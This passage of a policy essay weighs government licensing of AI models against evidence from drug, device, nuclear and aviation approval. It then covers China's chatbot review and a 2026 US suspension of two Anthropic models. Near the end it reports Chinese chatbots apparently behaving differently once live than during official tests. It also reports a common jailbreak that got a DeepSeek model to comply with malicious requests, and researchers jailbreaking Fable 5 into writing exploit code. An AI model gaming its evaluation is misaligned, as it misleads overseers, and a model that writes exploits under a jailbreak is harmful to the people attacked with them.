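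Current American proposals mostly seem to avoid this problem. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts would all leave stronger state laws in place, which suggests that state lawsuits would survive too. Saying so in the text would be safer, given how broadly the Court read the word "requirements" in Riegel. The 2023 framework from Blumenthal and Hawley combined licences with a right for injured people to sue. But an early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their model. Certification under that bill was voluntary, but a mandatory licence with the same defence would be close to what the critics warn about.

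Even if a licence didn't formally protect a developer from liability, it could help in court. The judge in Levine's case let the jury consider that Wyeth had followed the FDA's rules, but told them this didn't prove the warnings were adequate. An AI developer could likewise present its licence as evidence of care, and some juries would probably find that persuasive.

### Do people take more risks when products get safer?

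In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment, such as seat belts. Peltzman concluded that other factors, mainly less careful driving, had cancelled out almost all of that benefit. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

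Later studies usually found a smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers offset some of the benefit, but that the safer cars still saved many lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws in 2003 and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that it made people drive carelessly.

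Anti-lock brakes are better evidence for Peltzman's view. In an experiment in Munich, taxis with these brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, because the drivers who had them drove more aggressively. Drivers can feel better brakes on every trip, but a padded dashboard makes no difference until a crash. James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, argued in 2000 that people offset a safety measure mainly when they notice it, it affects them, they gain something by taking more risk, and they are free to do so.

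By those standards, users would respond unevenly to an AI licence. Many people who chat with a licensed model would never think about the licence. A company that pays staff to check a model's work would have a strong reason to notice the licence, because less checking saves money. In Tsoy's game, travel agencies cut their safety work when the developer did more, and total safety stayed the same. Total safety would fall only if the agencies cut more than the developer added.

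### Is a licence a false sense of security?

Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that government certification of AI models would provide "at most a false sense of security", though he accepts that it could reduce some risks. Certification would therefore make people less safe if the harm from their reduced caution outweighed the benefit of safer models.

If a licence makes users less careful, it is more likely to do net harm when it improves the model only slightly. Suppose a law firm uses a model that gets 4% of its answers wrong. Staff check half the answers and catch every error in that half, so 2% of all answers are wrong and go uncaught. If a licence cuts the error rate to 3% but staff then check less than a third of the answers, more errors get through than before. If the licence cuts the error rate to 2%, no more errors get through than before, even if staff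 stop checking altogether.

People misread official approval. In a 2011 survey of American adults, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, and 25% wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. An AI licence would be even easier to misread, because most proposals concentrate on catastrophic dangers. An authority might approve a model because it can't help much with making a biological weapon, and users might conclude that it gives reliable advice about their medicines.

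Lyons's argument is weaker for catastrophes. Someone who catches an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped make it, and more careful use by ordinary customers would not have protected them. False confidence could still matter if it led governments or hospitals to prepare less.

Recent experiments suggest that labels change what people think of an AI system more than how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that was too ready to agree with them. Labels warning about this reduced people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and had only a limited effect on how far it swayed them. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference.

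Research on certificates is less clear. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns software that gives investment advice, cites some earlier studies in which labels had no effect on trust, and others suggesting that labels increase trust only in systems that people don't already trust much. It also raises the possibility that a certificate could change how people invest without changing how much they say they trust the system, in which case surveys about trust would miss the effect. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people distinguished between trusting a label and trusting the AI behind it, and one doubted that he could rely on a label about something so specific.

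None of these experiments tested a government licence, which might influence people more than a label from a company or a researcher. A good test would give people the same model with and without a notice of approval, include some wrong answers, and count how many they caught.

### When more trust makes people safer

Extra trust in an approved product can also be justified. Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued in 2010 that approval can increase confidence in a whole market by keeping bad products out, which makes people more willing to use the good ones.

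In a hypothetical case, developers offer hospitals 100 AI tools. Half would each save 10 lives a year and half would each cause 12 deaths, but hospitals can't tell which are which. The average tool would cause a net loss of one life a year, so a careful hospital uses none of them. If an authority rejects 40 of the 50 harmful tools, the remaining 60 save a net average of about 6.3 lives each a year, and the hospital is right to start using them. If the authority rejects only five harmful tools, the average remaining tool still causes a net loss of about 0.4 lives a year. A hospital that trusts the licence anyway does harm that its earlier caution would have prevented.

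There is some evidence from medicine that strict requirements can create justified confidence. Galasso and Luo cite a 2020 study by Matthew Grennan and Robert Town of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. It found that strict quality requirements encouraged doctors to adopt new stents by easing their doubts about them. However, doctors are better placed than most chatbot users to judge what an approval means.

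An authority could reduce misplaced trust by publishing which dangers it had tested for and forbidding developers to advertise the licence as a general endorsement. American rules already treat it as misleading for a company to suggest that clearance, a lighter review for medical devices, amounts to official approval. In Schwartz and Woloshin's experiment, a short explanation of what approval does and doesn't mean led more people to choose the better drug, so plain wording can correct at least some misplaced trust.

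## Has approval before sale made other technologies safer overall?

Regulators approved both Volkswagen's diesels and the Boeing 737 MAX, but failures like these can't show whether people would have been safer without an approval requirement. To find out, we would need to know what companies would have sold without that requirement and how many people those products would have hurt.

Nobody can directly count the people whom approval rules saved or harmed. Patients who escaped a dangerous drug because it never went on sale don't know it and appear in no statistics, and patients who died waiting for a useful drug are almost as hard to identify. The effect of approval rules is also hard to isolate because they tended to arrive together with better science, and often just after a disaster that would have made companies more careful anyway. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards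 developed alongside pharmacology and experimental methods, so we can't attribute all of the improvement in drug safety over those decades to the FDA's veto.

Sometimes the required tests show the harm they prevented. Pfizer hoped that its drug torcetrapib would prevent heart attacks, and it raised "good" cholesterol by 72%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 of those who didn't, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in 2006. If no regulator had expected large trials, Pfizer could have sold torcetrapib on its cholesterol results alone. It might still have run the trial to convince doctors, though, so we can't say how many of the lives saved were due to the approval rule.

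### Thalidomide and the laws of 1938 and 1962

The FDA's most famous success was keeping the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Companies sold it in dozens of other countries from the late 1950s, and it caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked it because the manufacturer hadn't tested it adequately.

Some Americans took thalidomide anyway. Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the law exempted drugs that doctors were trying out as research, and that almost nobody supervised the research. Doctors didn't have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The company gave 1,200 doctors more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, 624 of whom were reportedly pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities.

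Kelsey stopped thalidomide using a 1938 law, though people often credit the 1962 drug amendments, which Congress passed in response. Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency didn't object in time. This was closer to the blocking power in some current AI bills than to a licence. Thalidomide is strong evidence for having someone examine a product before sale, but weaker evidence that the authority needs full licensing power. Seidman thinks the escape also took luck, and a degree of dedication and courage that no system should count on.

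The 1962 law turned the FDA's power to block new drugs into a licensing requirement. No new drug could go on sale until the FDA had decided it was safe and effective, however long that took. The law also let the FDA supervise tests on people, through which thalidomide had reached American patients. An AI licence that covered only release would leave a similar gap, because companies could still use unlicensed models internally.

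### What the 1962 law cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) argued that the 1962 law did patients more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active chemicals each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, based on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed, predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

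According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year they would have wasted on ineffective drugs. But it cost them $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because companies faced less competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

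The $100 million figure is the weak point. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless new drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs would have fallen as the doctors found out. Demand had barely changed after four years, so he concluded that there had been little waste. This assumes that doctors can tell whether a drug works, but Seidman observes that they generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, since many patients get better anyway. When the FDA had scientists review the drugs it had let through between 1938 and 1962, far more turned out to be useless than Peltzman's method implied. By 1984, the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective.

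His estimate of the missing drugs is also less reliable than it looks. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In his model, changes in demand account for that drop, but he fitted the model to only 15 years of data, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

More importantly for AI, the 1973 paper leaves out the law's effect on drug safety. Peltzman covered safety in a longer study, which compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman calls this analysis highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent or which advances it would delay.

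Beta blockers, a family of heart drugs, show why it is hard to tell whether requiring approval before sale makes a technology safer overall. Britain approved several of them years before the United States did, and later trials proved that some prevent deaths after a heart attack, so the American delay probably killed people. But American caution also spared patients practolol, a beta blocker that Britain had approved. It damaged patients' eyes, in some cases blinding them, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

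A faster review can avoid some of these harms without dropping the tests. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The manufacturers still had to test the vaccines on tens of thousands of people first.

### Problems found after approval

Approval misses many risks. Downing and colleagues, in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay reported that 32% of the drugs ran into at least one new safety problem. There were 123 such events:

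- three withdrawals from the market;
- 61 boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label;
- 59 other safety announcements.

Half of the affected drugs went more than four years before the first problem was found, mainly because the trials were small. Most of the trials that decide an approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. Even if none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect one person in 350, and a trial that short cannot detect harm that takes years to develop.

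Safety events came to light after approval for 32% of the 222 drugs, but most were warnings and only three drugs were withdrawn as unsafe, so 32% would overstate the failure rate. Downing told Pharmacy Times that these discoveries suggest the FDA takes safety seriously throughout a drug's life, but that many patients take a drug before its risks are clear. The study had no comparison group of unapproved drugs, so it couldn't measure how much worse things would have been without approval. It does show that an approval authority depends heavily on monitoring after release.

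Monitoring of drugs after approval is often poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

The FDA also approves some drugs for serious diseases early, on less evidence. In Downing and colleagues' data, these drugs had about 2.2 times as many later safety events as the rest. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 needed some later safety action, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons. For someone with an incurable cancer, the extra risk may well be worth taking.

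### Do review deadlines let dangerous drugs through?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of FDA reviews, and the agency has promised quicker decisions in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, the FDA aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

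Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote the paper on an FDA for AI, suspected that reviewers rushed to meet these deadlines. In 2008, he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drugs approved since the deadlines began. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures, which appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline, 15% later needed a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so misclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

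*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) confirmed with more data that decisions pile up just before deadlines, and again linked these decisions to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they saw as errors in the data, accounted for other differences between the drugs, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both Carpenter and Nardinelli, who was an FDA economist, had a stake in the answer.

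Downing and colleagues' results were closer to Carpenter's. They found that drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as other drugs. However, they also found fewer than half as many events for drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. If haste were the only problem, those drugs should have had more events. Reviewers probably finish the easy cases quickly and are still debating the hard ones when the deadline arrives, which could explain at least part of Carpenter's result.

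Officials also seem to rush when no formal deadline is near. In a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li report that nearly 19% of drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Smaller surges came at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges led to more hospitalisations and deaths, even compared with drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Cohen and colleagues estimate 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year, but say the overall effect on patients is unclear, since regulators may otherwise be too cautious and the rushed drugs also help people.

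This does not show that approval made medicine more dangerous, because without it all those drugs would have been on sale anyway, and sooner. But an AI licence without a deadline can keep a safer model off the market indefinitely, while a tight deadline could lead officials to approve the models they are least sure about. Cohen and colleagues suggest re-reviewing products approved during a rush, which an AI authority could also do fairly cheaply.

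### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medical devices offer a better comparison, because for years Europe and the United States regulated the same products differently. In the United States, the makers of high-risk devices had to convince the FDA that a device was safe and effective, usually with a large trial. In Europe, they had to convince a private certification body that it was safe and performed as intended. Devices therefore tended to reach European patients first. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 new heart devices sold in Europe. Only seven had also been approved in the United States, three to seven years later than in Europe.

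Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of the 232 devices that Europe approved first and 14% of the 77 that the United States approved first. After adjusting for device type, company size and other differences, they estimated that the risk of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.2.

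This is some of the best evidence that a stricter approval system keeps worse products off the market, but an alert doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was hurt, and companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first because approval was easier to get there. The FDA could also see how a device had done in Europe before deciding, so Americans were safer partly because Europeans had tried devices first. If every country had waited like the United States, nobody would have had that information.

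European records may also miss many problems. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, describes an attempt to get basic facts, such as the supporting clinical evidence, about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain. Only four manufacturers supplied any. According to *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe*, some doctors who implant devices think reporting problems is unnecessary or pointless. If Europe missed more problems than the United States did, the real gap is larger than the one Hwang and colleagues measured.

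Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, asked whether the extra American testing was worth the delay. They used monthly hospital data on coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. American doctors could choose from 11 stents on average and Europeans from 39, and when a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it about ten months earlier. But doctors knew much less about the stents sold only in Europe. Only 20% of these had a published trial, with an average of 280 patients, compared with 85% and 1,313 patients for stents sold in the United States.

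European doctors used the American trials too. While a stent was in an American trial, its use in Europe rose and became steadier. Neither happened with stents that had no such trial. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* quotes Hwang or a co-author as saying that clinicians in Europe seem to be "understandably and justifiably waiting" for the American results.

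Grennan and Town then built a model of how doctors choose stents and used it to find the best length of trial. In the model, patients did best when companies had to test for 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required, which was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. This result depended heavily on the assumptions. The ranges in the table come from two guesses about how many companies would stay in the market if testing cost more.

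| Assumption | Best extra testing beyond Europe's rules | Gain for patients |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated for stents | 16–17 months | 5.2–6.7% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 9–17 months | 3.9–6.7% |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 1–5 months | 0.1–0.2% |
| New stents vary twice as much in quality | 19 months | 12.1–13.7% |
| Trials are one-fifth as informative | 0–1 months | 0–0.1% |
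| Trials are five times as informative | 10–12 months | 14.2–15.3% |

The study doesn't show what would happen with no safety review, because both systems had one. "Gain" also means the overall value of the stents to patients, not lives saved. And Grennan and Town took the stents as given, so they didn't count any that companies never invented because American testing cost too much. Still, their result runs against Peltzman's. He thought patients lost by having fewer products, but Grennan and Town found that patients were better off with fewer products and better information about them.

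They also calculated that if doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, the extra testing before sale would be unnecessary and the total benefit from stents would rise by 15% to 18%. However, they found that doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' outcomes.

### Nuclear power and the coal it could have replaced

Critics of approval have their strongest case in nuclear power, where a rule could make each reactor safer and still lead to more deaths if it meant burning more coal. Reactors need a licence almost everywhere. According to Our World in Data, nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Coal causes about 24.6, nearly all through air pollution. The World Health Organization's estimates of deaths from Chernobyl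 range from about 4,000 to 9,000. In 2006, Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 cancer deaths, which would raise the nuclear figure to about 1. In 2009, Alexey Yablokov and colleagues claimed about 985,000 deaths, which would raise it to about 10, still less than half the figure for coal.

Licensing has probably helped keep nuclear power's death rate low. American reactors had to have a strong containment building. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and nobody has found a clear increase in deaths. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no such building, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Japan had licensed the reactors at Fukushima, but that didn't prevent the 2011 disaster, which a commission set up by its parliament blamed partly on collusion between the regulators and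 the company.

Suppose reactors would have been 100 times as deadly without licensing and killed 3 people per terawatt-hour, an assumption very generous to licensing. Licensing then saves about 3 lives for every terawatt-hour that still comes from reactors. But whenever its cost leads a utility to burn coal instead, about 22 more people die per terawatt-hour than if the utility had used an unlicensed reactor. On these figures, licensing causes more deaths than it prevents once about 12% of the electricity moves from reactors to coal.

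American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, about as many reactors as they ever had running at once. On the same assumptions, licensing did more harm than good if it caused just 15 or so of these cancellations and coal supplied the power instead. But many of the cancellations had other causes. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities didn't need some of the planned plants, and high interest rates made large construction projects very expensive.

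Researchers disagree about how much of the cost of reactors came from regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost. Over the 1970s, he wrote, a plant of the same size came to need 41% more steel and 50% more piping, and builders sometimes had to redo finished work when a rule changed. In a more detailed study in 2020, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. But some of the extra supervision may have been there to satisfy inspectors, which would bring these findings closer to Cohen's.

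Estimates of the lives lost are therefore uncertain too. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if its costs had kept falling and its use had kept growing as they did before the 1970s. That assumes reactors would now cost about a tenth of what they do, which is hard to believe. A 2017 study by Edson Severnini is much narrower but more convincing. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator stepped up its inspections, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down its reactors. Coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. Severnini found more air pollution near those plants and signs that babies born there weighed less.

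So American nuclear regulation quite plausibly cost more lives than it saved, though nobody has proved it. If it did, the cause was lenient treatment of coal as well as strict licensing. Old coal plants escaped the rules on sulphur for decades. If their owners had had to pay for the illness the plants caused, utilities would have had a reason to build reactors even at the higher price. For AI, the equivalent of coal would be a dangerous existing alternative that new models would have replaced without licensing. Older models don't obviously fit that description, because they are less capable of causing a catastrophe.

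### Commercial aviation

Airliners have one of the best safety records of any technology that needs approval before sale. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. By that measure, flying became about 39 times as safe.

An aircraft's design needs approval before an airline can carry passengers in it, but this certification can't explain all of the improvement in air safety. Jet engines proved more reliable than piston engines, radar and weather forecasts improved, and airlines trained their crews to question a captain's mistakes. After the 1974 crash near Dulles airport, the American authorities made airlines fit aircraft already in service with alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Airlines also learn from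 every crash, because independent investigators publish the causes. And airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which frighten customers away.

Differences between countries suggest that certification is only one of the things that make flying safe. Airlines around the world fly much the same Boeing and Airbus models, which the same few authorities have certified. Yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death was more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Certification can't explain that gap, which probably comes from differences in maintenance, airports, pilots and the authorities that supervise airlines.

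Small private aircraft provide a rough test of whether certification improves safety. Americans can build their own aircraft from plans or kits without getting the design approved. In 2011, these home-built aircraft made up about 10% of small private aircraft but had 21% of the fatal accidents, according to a study by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. This is consistent with design approval saving lives, but amateurs also build and test-fly these aircraft, and the people who choose them may take more risks in general.

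Evidence from small aircraft also suggests that approval requirements can reduce safety. Many crashes happen because pilots fly too slowly and the wings stop producing enough lift. An inexpensive instrument can warn them, but for years few private aircraft had one, partly because approval was expensive. The FAA simplified the approval in 2014. It later replaced many of its detailed design rules for small aircraft with broader safety goals, partly to get new safety equipment into use sooner. The agency could fix the problem by making one kind of approval easier, without abandoning certification.

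### Where AI differs

Approval before sale seems to have made medical devices, aircraft and probably drugs safer, but nuclear power is a serious exception. How far this applies to AI depends on a few features of the technology.

Drug regulators in the United States had decades to learn. Carpenter and Ezell describe how they began in 1906 with the power to remove bad drugs already on sale, added a safety review in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI developers replace their models every few months, so the extra 16 or 17 months of testing that suited stents would take longer than most frontier models last. By the time a typical problem emerged after approval, the model would be long out of date. But testing a chatbot doesn't require recruiting patients, so a regulator could learn a lot in weeks.

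AI also lacks agreed tests, and two safety benchmarks can disagree completely about whether the same answers are safe. In Grennan and Town's model of the stent market, testing did almost nothing for patients when trials were one-fifth as informative. Carpenter and Ezell warn that tests tend to cover only the scenarios people have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. But Grennan and Town's model also gives a reason to want better AI tests, because testing was worth the most when new products varied widely in quality.

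AI models also differ from drugs and medical devices in how easily they can be copied. A rejected drug left on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief can copy a rejected model and run it. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, ask whether approval should begin before release, with the training run or the data centre. If monitoring after release reveals a danger, a developer that runs its model only on its own computers can correct every copy at once, which no stent maker can do. The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct the copies that others have downloaded.

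Drug trials work because the harms are usually common enough to count, while the worst AI harms might happen once or never. Nuclear engineers have tried to estimate the risk of rare accidents by combining the failure rates of individual parts, such as pumps and valves. In 1975, a study for the American nuclear regulator estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. Reactors around the world have now run for about 20,000 years in total, and five cores have melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The study covered only American designs, but its estimate was still probably too optimistic, even though nuclear engineers understood the parts of a reactor far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

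An authority would also have to make sure that developers carried out the tests and reported the results truthfully. Carpenter and Ezell regard this, together with the lack of well-defined risks and large samples, as the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. American agencies employ more than 60,000 people to examine banks, and nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. Frontier training runs are hard to hide, however, which helps. Drug regulation also offers fairly encouraging evidence that competition between countries need not weaken rules. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States, and many people expected the weaker rules to prevail, but Europe tightened its rules, and many observers now consider them stricter than the American ones.

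*Certified Safe* (2024) is more hopeful about approval for frontier AI and calls for "earnest consideration" of it, but lists preparations that governments should seriously pursue before they apply it to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, could teach regulators what they need to know. But they see a danger in going step by step, because the most severe AI disasters might be hard to recover from. By contrast, the country was able to recover from its drug disasters, and Congress passed better laws in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, and in 1962, after thalidomide.

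## What happened where governments already review AI models before release?

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed the government's acceptance before they can open a chatbot to the public. In June 2026, the United States began reviewing some frontier models too. These systems are the closest test so far of the critics' predictions, though neither is exactly what American supporters of licensing propose. China's review is compulsory but mainly concerns what a chatbot says, and the American review, which covers dangerous abilities, is officially voluntary.

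### China's test for chatbots

China's interim rules on generative AI require a review of any service for the Chinese public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The company assesses the service's security and files the results with its provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials also test the model with questions, and the case then goes to the national office. The process works much like a licence because the company has to wait for the regulator to accept the submission, although the rules call it a filing. The rules don't cover models that a company only researches or uses internally.

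A technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks that the assessment must cover. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include unfair business practices, invasions of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company writes its own banks of test questions and has to reach these pass marks:

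| Questions | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| On all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| That the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused every question would pass the second test but fail the third, which requires it to answer at least 285 of the 300 permitted questions on subjects such as China's history and political system.

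The pass marks suit common faults better than rare disasters. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which might be tolerable for biased remarks but not for instructions for making a nerve agent. The standard includes an instruction for developers to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help someone make biological weapons, but no test for them.

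### How Chinese developers responded

Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services. Some applications took much longer than Baidu's. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time, for reasons the company didn't fully understand, and that the whole process took months. Still, China's best models are only months behind the American ones, so the review has not crippled the industry.

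The same newspaper found what looks like test gaming. A developer in Shanghai said that models have to answer questions during the test, but nobody is watching once they go live, so some then refuse to discuss President Xi Jinping at all. Companies also put filters around their models to catch forbidden subjects. This is one newspaper's reporting, but it fits a study in which Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused far more of them and gave more inaccurate answers. The review isn't the only cause, since censorship also shapes the Chinese text that models learn from, and companies would fear punishment for a forbidden answer even without a review.

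The critics' argument depends more on whether this work on content came at the expense of work on serious dangers. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak to get round its safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. That summer, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave failing grades for safety to both Chinese companies it assessed.

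These two results show only that a company can satisfy a demanding review of content and still release a model that readily helps criminals. They don't show that the review made Chinese models more dangerous. CAISI is an American agency that was testing a foreign rival, and it ran DeepSeek's model from its downloaded weights, without the filters that protect the company's own service. The Future of Life Institute also gave poor grades to Meta and xAI, which had not faced such a review. Nobody has compared how much Chinese developers tested for catastrophic risks before and after August 2023, and most of them had barely started building large models by then.

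The rules cover public services in China, so they give little protection to someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it without the filters. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. There is no good evidence that the review pushed Chinese companies to publish weights. They had other strong reasons, such as winning users abroad when American chip controls made it hard to serve everyone themselves.

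### The American order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic's first Mythos model showed how well AI could break into computers. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps choose for early access.

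The order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president couldn't have created one anyway without a law authorising it. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and the government has other powers over technology, including export controls, which it used ten days later.

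The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system could miss important models if developers declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify for review.

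### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, the directive was the first export control on particular AI models rather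 than on chips and other hardware.

The directive came three days after release and applied to a single company's models, so it was not a licence. But Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could sell the models again, much as a licence applicant would.

Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

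The government said much less in public. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials may have had evidence they didn't publish, and the claim that the jailbreak was minor comes mostly from Anthropic. Some outsiders agreed with it, however. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Tech Policy Press that a great many public models could do what the jailbreak had got Fable 5 to do.

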